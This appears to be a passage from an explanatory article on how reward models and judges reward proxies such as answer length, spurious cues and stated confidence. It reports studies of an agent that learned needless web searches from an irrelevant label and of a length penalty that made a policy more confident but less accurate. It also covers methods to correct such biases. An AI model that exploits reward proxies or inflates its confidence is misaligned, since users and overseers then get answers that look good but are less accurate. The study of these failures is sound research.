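To find out whether a judge favours a feature, developers can compare the scores of outputs that have it and outputs that don't, as OpenAI did with its goblins. The comparison is reliable only if the two sets are otherwise alike. It also depends on which outputs the developers compare. Suppose a judge scores two answers to each of two questions:

| Question | Length of answer | Score |
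|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 words | 3.0 |
| Easy | 100 words | 4.0 |
| Hard | 150 words | 2.5 |
| Hard | 200 words | 3.5 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero, but for each question, the longer answer scores one point more. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so it would reward longer answers, even though an audit that pooled the questions would show no bias.

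### An agent that searches because of a label

A proxy can also affect an intermediate step without changing the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in an agent, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the ability to search the web or run Python code. They trained it with GRPO for 30 steps on 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 mathematical problems, for which Python is useful. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whichever tools the agent used.

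In each training run, the researchers attached one irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. In one run, every factual question began with a line giving a web index as its source. Other runs used a "[REFERENCE]" tag or an instruction to enclose the final answer in tags.

They then gave the trained agent mathematical problems with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of school problems that they had not used in training. Web searches were unnecessary for both. The effect of the cue is

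P(search | problem with the cue) − P(search | same problem without it)

The table gives the search rates with and without each cue, and the difference in percentage points:

| Cue attached to factual questions in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 22.6% and 2.7% (+19.9) | 40.1% and 0.9% (+39.2) |
| Answer tags | 23.4% and 1.7% (+21.7) | 9.5% and 0.0% (+9.5) |
| "[REFERENCE]" tag | 9.5% and 1.8% (+7.7) | 21.3% and 1.2% (+20.1) |

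Adding a cue raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in agents trained without one, so the large increases came from the association in training, not from the cue's wording alone.

A test that checked only the final answers could have missed this habit. On GSM8K, the web-index line raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The answer tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. In training, the cue appeared only on factual questions, so the reward gave the agent no reason to ignore it.

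Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer tags indicated a factual question. When 80% or 90% of tagged questions were factual, the tags still raised the search rate by about 12 points on DeepMath and 9 on GSM8K. At 70%, the increase was zero on both, and at lower levels it never exceeded 2.1 points. They suggest there may be a threshold, although one run at each level is too few to locate it.

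### Whether competence creates the shortcut

In other runs, Yang and colleagues attached cues associated with programming to the mathematical problems, then looked for unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. The cues were a notebook header, the opening line of a Python script and a "[CODE]" tag. They also swapped the cues, attaching the programming cues to factual questions and the search cues to mathematical problems. The table shows the largest increase in unnecessary tool use in each arrangement:

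| Questions with the cue in training | Search cues | Programming cues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | +39.2 points (searches) | +3.5 points (searches) |
| Mathematical | +2.2 points (Python) | +5.2 points (Python) |

Training with cues explains only part of the 5.2-point increase, because the same cue raised the use of Python by 3.4 points in the untrained agent and by 4.1 points in an agent trained without cues.

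Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent learned. Its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions during training but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematical problems. They conclude that a shortcut formed only for the tool the agent had learned to use well, and that a match in meaning between the cue and the tool strengthened it. They warn that agents may become more prone to such shortcuts as they improve.

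Learning might matter because, under the policy-gradient formula, training makes a tool call more likely in proportion to how much the call improves the advantage. If searching helps with factual questions, training increases searching on them, and the agent may come to associate the increase with anything those questions have in common, including the cue. If Python does not help, training increases its use very little, so the agent has little increase to associate with a cue.

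On this account, however, the shortcut depends on how much the agent is still learning rather than on how competent it is. An agent that already searched whenever it needed to would gain little from further training, so it might be less likely to pick up the cue. The experiment cannot separate the effects of learning and competence, because the agent became competent at factual questions during the same 30 steps. A better test would add the cue only after the agent had learned to search.

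The comparison also doesn't separate competence from task type, since the agent improved only on factual questions. Researchers could test this by attaching programming cues to problems the agent learns to solve with Python. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model with artificial cues and a single random seed for each run. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, though an increase of 39 points is unlikely to be.

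### A penalty for unnecessary calls

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues changed the reward to

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, received the question, the tool and the agent's input to the tool. It was instructed to label the tool necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it. The penalty for unnecessary calls reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.5 after one such call and to 0 after two. After three, a correct answer gets less reward than a wrong answer with no calls.

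With the penalty, the agent searched on no more than 0.3% of the mathematical problems, and the cues made a difference of at most 0.3 points. In all six comparisons, its accuracy on problems with a cue was higher with the penalty than without it.

Yang and colleagues report the effects of the penalty only for mathematical problems, where searching was never useful, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well. The trained agent's search rate and accuracy on factual questions would show whether it had learned when to search or had just stopped searching. Under its instructions, the judge also counts double-checking as unnecessary, so the penalty could discourage useful checks.

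### Training for the worst group

Researchers had developed several ways to remove known shortcuts from classifiers before they began to study them in agents. In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and others proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which changes what training tries to minimise. If group g makes up a share α_g of the training examples and has an average loss of L_g, the two objectives are

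ordinary training: minimise Σ α_g L_g

group DRO: minimise the largest L_g

Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures. A rule based on the background has a loss of 0.1 when they match and 3 when they don't, while a harder rule based on the bird has a loss of 0.3 in every group. Ordinary training favours the background rule because its average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.245, below the bird rule's 0.3. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, which is 3 for the background rule and 0.3 for the bird rule, so it favours the bird rule.

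The method requires a group label for every training example, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption. It can also fail if a large network memorises the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst. Sagawa and others therefore stressed regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that by 2022, group DRO had the best results on several benchmarks. But they also cite a 2021 finding that simply giving small groups more weight, or removing examples from large ones, could be competitive with careful tuning. This suggests that much of group DRO's benefit came from knowing the groups rather than from its training objective.

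### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and others also proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. It looks for a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. The objective is to

minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w, Φ), where w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment e

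For example, suppose grass correctly indicates a cow 95% of the time in one country and 80% in another. The best classifier based on grass would be 95% confident in the first country and 80% in the second. No single classifier based on grass is best in both, so the condition rules grass out. If the animal's shape is 90% reliable in both countries, a classifier based on shape satisfies the condition.

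The method cannot remove a proxy that is equally reliable in every environment. If grass were 95% reliable in both countries, it would satisfy the condition and have a lower loss than shape.

Unstable proxies can also combine into one that looks stable. Suppose grass correctly indicates whether a picture shows a cow 90% of the time in the first country and 70% in the second, while a fence does so 70% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. If their errors are independent, a picture of a cow contains both cues 63% of the time, one of them 34% and neither 3%, in both countries. A classifier that counts the cues therefore works equally well in both, but would fail in a third country where neither cue was correlated with cows. Adding that country to the training data would expose the problem.

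Researchers later tried to relax the requirements. Ye and colleagues describe a 2021 method that infers unlabelled environments. They also cite a 2022 analysis which found that such methods can remove misleading features only if the groups meet two conditions, called falsity exposure and label balance. Dividing the data into groups is therefore not enough by itself.

### Retraining the last layer

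The Waterbirds results suggest a simpler repair. Even the network trained with backgrounds that always matched the birds did well when the backgrounds were grey, so it had learned useful information about the birds, but the background had too much influence on its answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a picture was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose each part is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the network calculates

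score = 1 × bird + 2 × background

For a water bird on land, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the network gives the wrong answer. With weights of 3 and 1 instead, the score is 3 − 1 = +2, and the answer is right.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers of the network fixed and learns new weights for the last layer. If f(x) stands for the features that the earlier layers calculate and y is +1 or −1, the new weights w minimise the average of

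log(1 + e^(−y w·f(x)))

over a small set with equal numbers from each group, together with a regularisation term. This is ordinary logistic regression. The set should consist of new examples, because reusing the training data gave worse results. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best existing ones on standard benchmarks at much lower cost. It also reduced the reliance of large ImageNet classifiers on backgrounds and texture after a few minutes of training on a single graphics processor.

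Shah and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of a digit above a vehicle, and the classifiers relied entirely on the digit. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment and added versions with clothes or harder digits in place of vehicles. When the upper digit always matched the label in training, the networks were wrong on every picture in the worst mismatched group. For clothes and harder digits, a new last layer could still recover the ignored feature with high accuracy. For vehicles, it could do so only if the upper digit didn't match the label in at least a small share of the training pictures, such as 1%. A network may therefore not learn the causal feature well enough for a new last layer to recover it when the proxy is perfect and much simpler than the causal feature.

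Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

The bird example shows how both can be true. With a weight of 3 on the bird and 1 on the background, the classifier is right in all four groups, but the background still affects the score. If a water bird is partly hidden and the bird feature has a value of only 0.3, a land background gives a score of 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1, and the classifier is wrong again.

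In 2026, researchers still cited these methods as ways to correct classifiers. Yang and colleagues list all three but did not try any on their agent. The methods might not transfer easily to agents, because an agent makes a series of decisions and the proxy may affect only one of them.

### Teaching a reward model to ignore length

Kim and colleagues used their rewritten answers as training data for reward models. If a reward model scored the long answer A above the short answer B, but reversed that ranking when A was shortened, they added the shortened A and B as a new pair with B labelled as better. They also rewrote answers to keep the length but lose or distort some of the content, and labelled the originals as better. This produced about 412,000 training pairs.

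The choices of a reward model with only 3 billion parameters replaced the original preference labels. The method assumes that when two answers are equally long, the reward model's preference reflects their content. But the preference could also reflect confidence, formatting or any other proxy, and a model trained on the new labels would then learn that proxy.

Kim and colleagues tested the retrained models on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model matched people's choice in 24.9% of these pairs, and the fully retrained model did so in 49.3%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random. The model had therefore stopped favouring length, but it had not learned to recognise the better answer in these pairs. Retraining that adjusted only a small number of added parameters had no effect.

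A policy trained with the corrected reward model nevertheless did better than one trained with the original. Its length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent was 37.2%, compared with 19.0%, and its answers were 45% shorter on average. Without the adjustment, the improvement was smaller, from 28.5% to 32.6%. The corrected reward model may detect large differences in content, such as missing details, even though it fails on the harder pairs.

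### When a corrected bias returns

Another approach corrects the reward model's scores without changing the model. One method fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and score, then subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on five reward models in work first released in May 2026. On questions from AlpacaEval, a general benchmark, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037.

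That correlation pooled answers to different questions. Lamparth and colleagues then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They generated 64 answers to each question and calculated the correlation between length and score within each set. The table shows the results for the four newer reward models:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
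|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061, −0.099 | +0.030, +0.146 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | +0.134, −0.065 | +0.022, +0.112 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | +0.065, −0.138 | −0.005, +0.134 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | +0.088, −0.228 | −0.024, +0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, the correlation became stronger in three of the four models, but it now favoured shorter answers. On GSM8K, it became stronger in all four and favoured longer ones. The fifth and oldest model, which started with a strong preference for longer answers, improved on both datasets.

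The damage was mostly small. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores. On AlpacaEval, answers chosen with the correction won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons against answers chosen without it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

Fein and colleagues' correction did better. It compares long and short answers to the same question, finds the pattern in the reward model's internal activity that distinguishes them, and removes that pattern. It weakened the correlation within questions for all five models on AlpacaEval, and for four of them the chosen answers won slightly more than half of the comparisons. It may have worked better because, like best-of-N selection, it compares answers to the same question.

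### Moving the bias to another feature

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. Each figure is an average of four runs:

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Answer length, in tokens | Accuracy on factual questions | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% |
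| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 61%, so the model had not become less capable in general. Lamparth and colleagues call the change reward bias substitution. They suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which adds words and tends to get lower scores from reward models anyway, but they did not test this directly.

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of those points and greater confidence for only 4. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty reduced factual accuracy than that it redirected the policy towards sounding confident. It also used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

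Lamparth and colleagues prove that an audit of existing answers cannot always predict such an outcome. In their example, the judge's score is the sum of two proxies and the true quality. Call the proxies length and confidence, and suppose that a correction removes length from the score. If the features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, average quality changes by

−Cov(length, quality) / λ

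where λ is the weight of the divergence penalty, as before. Average confidence changes by −Cov(length, confidence) / λ. The result depends on how the features vary together in the starting policy's answers:

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Longer answers are worse | Quality rises and confidence stays the same |
| Rise together | Longer answers are worse | Quality rises and confidence falls |
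| Rise together | Longer answers are slightly better | Quality and confidence both fall |
| Unrelated | Longer answers are better | Quality falls and confidence stays the same |

The audited answers need not come from the starting policy, so they can be identical in all four cases. Knowing the true quality of every audited answer would therefore not help tell the cases apart. Lamparth and colleagues count the third case as substitution because their definition includes any change in another proxy, even a decrease.

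The proof does not apply when the audited answers come from the starting policy and λ is known. Developers could then estimate the effect by weighting each answer by e^(score/λ), though the estimate becomes unreliable if the trained policy moves far from the starting one.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy or select answers, then measuring both the quality of the answers and other likely proxies, such as confidence and flattery. They recommend repeating this with at least two starting policies. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

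### Proxies that nobody has named

Most of these repairs require someone to identify the proxy, or at least to supply groups or environments in which it behaves differently. Measuring several proxies at once can show that the bias did not move from one to another, but it may still have moved to a feature no one measured.

Some methods try to find the exceptions automatically. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a common design that trains one network in the ordinary way, treats the examples it fits poorly as a minority group, and gives them more weight when training a second network. If the first network relies on the background in Waterbirds, it should fit many of the 240 mismatched pictures poorly. But if 1% of the labels were wrong, it would also fit about 48 mislabelled pictures poorly, and the second network would learn more from those errors too.

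This design can't work when the proxy matches the label in every example, because there are no exceptions to find. The methods still need some knowledge of the proxy. Kirichenko and colleagues note that all these methods choose training settings using a separate validation set in which the minority groups are well represented.

For reward models, a program can propose features and test them with counterfactual pairs. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 audit of one of the Skywork reward models that tested 17 candidate features while keeping answer length fixed. The reward model favoured 10 features that a separate language model, used as a judge, disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. This kind of search can find proxies that people would not think of, but it depends on the judge being right, and the judge could share a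 bias with the reward model. The auditors also caution that a policy may not learn every bias in its reward model.

Yang and colleagues' penalty is based on a judgment of whether each search was necessary, so it can be applied without identifying the cue. It would discourage needless searches whether the agent was responding to a web-index line or to something nobody had noticed. But the judge has to know which steps a task requires, which is easier for a web search on a school mathematics problem than for a paragraph in a long argument.
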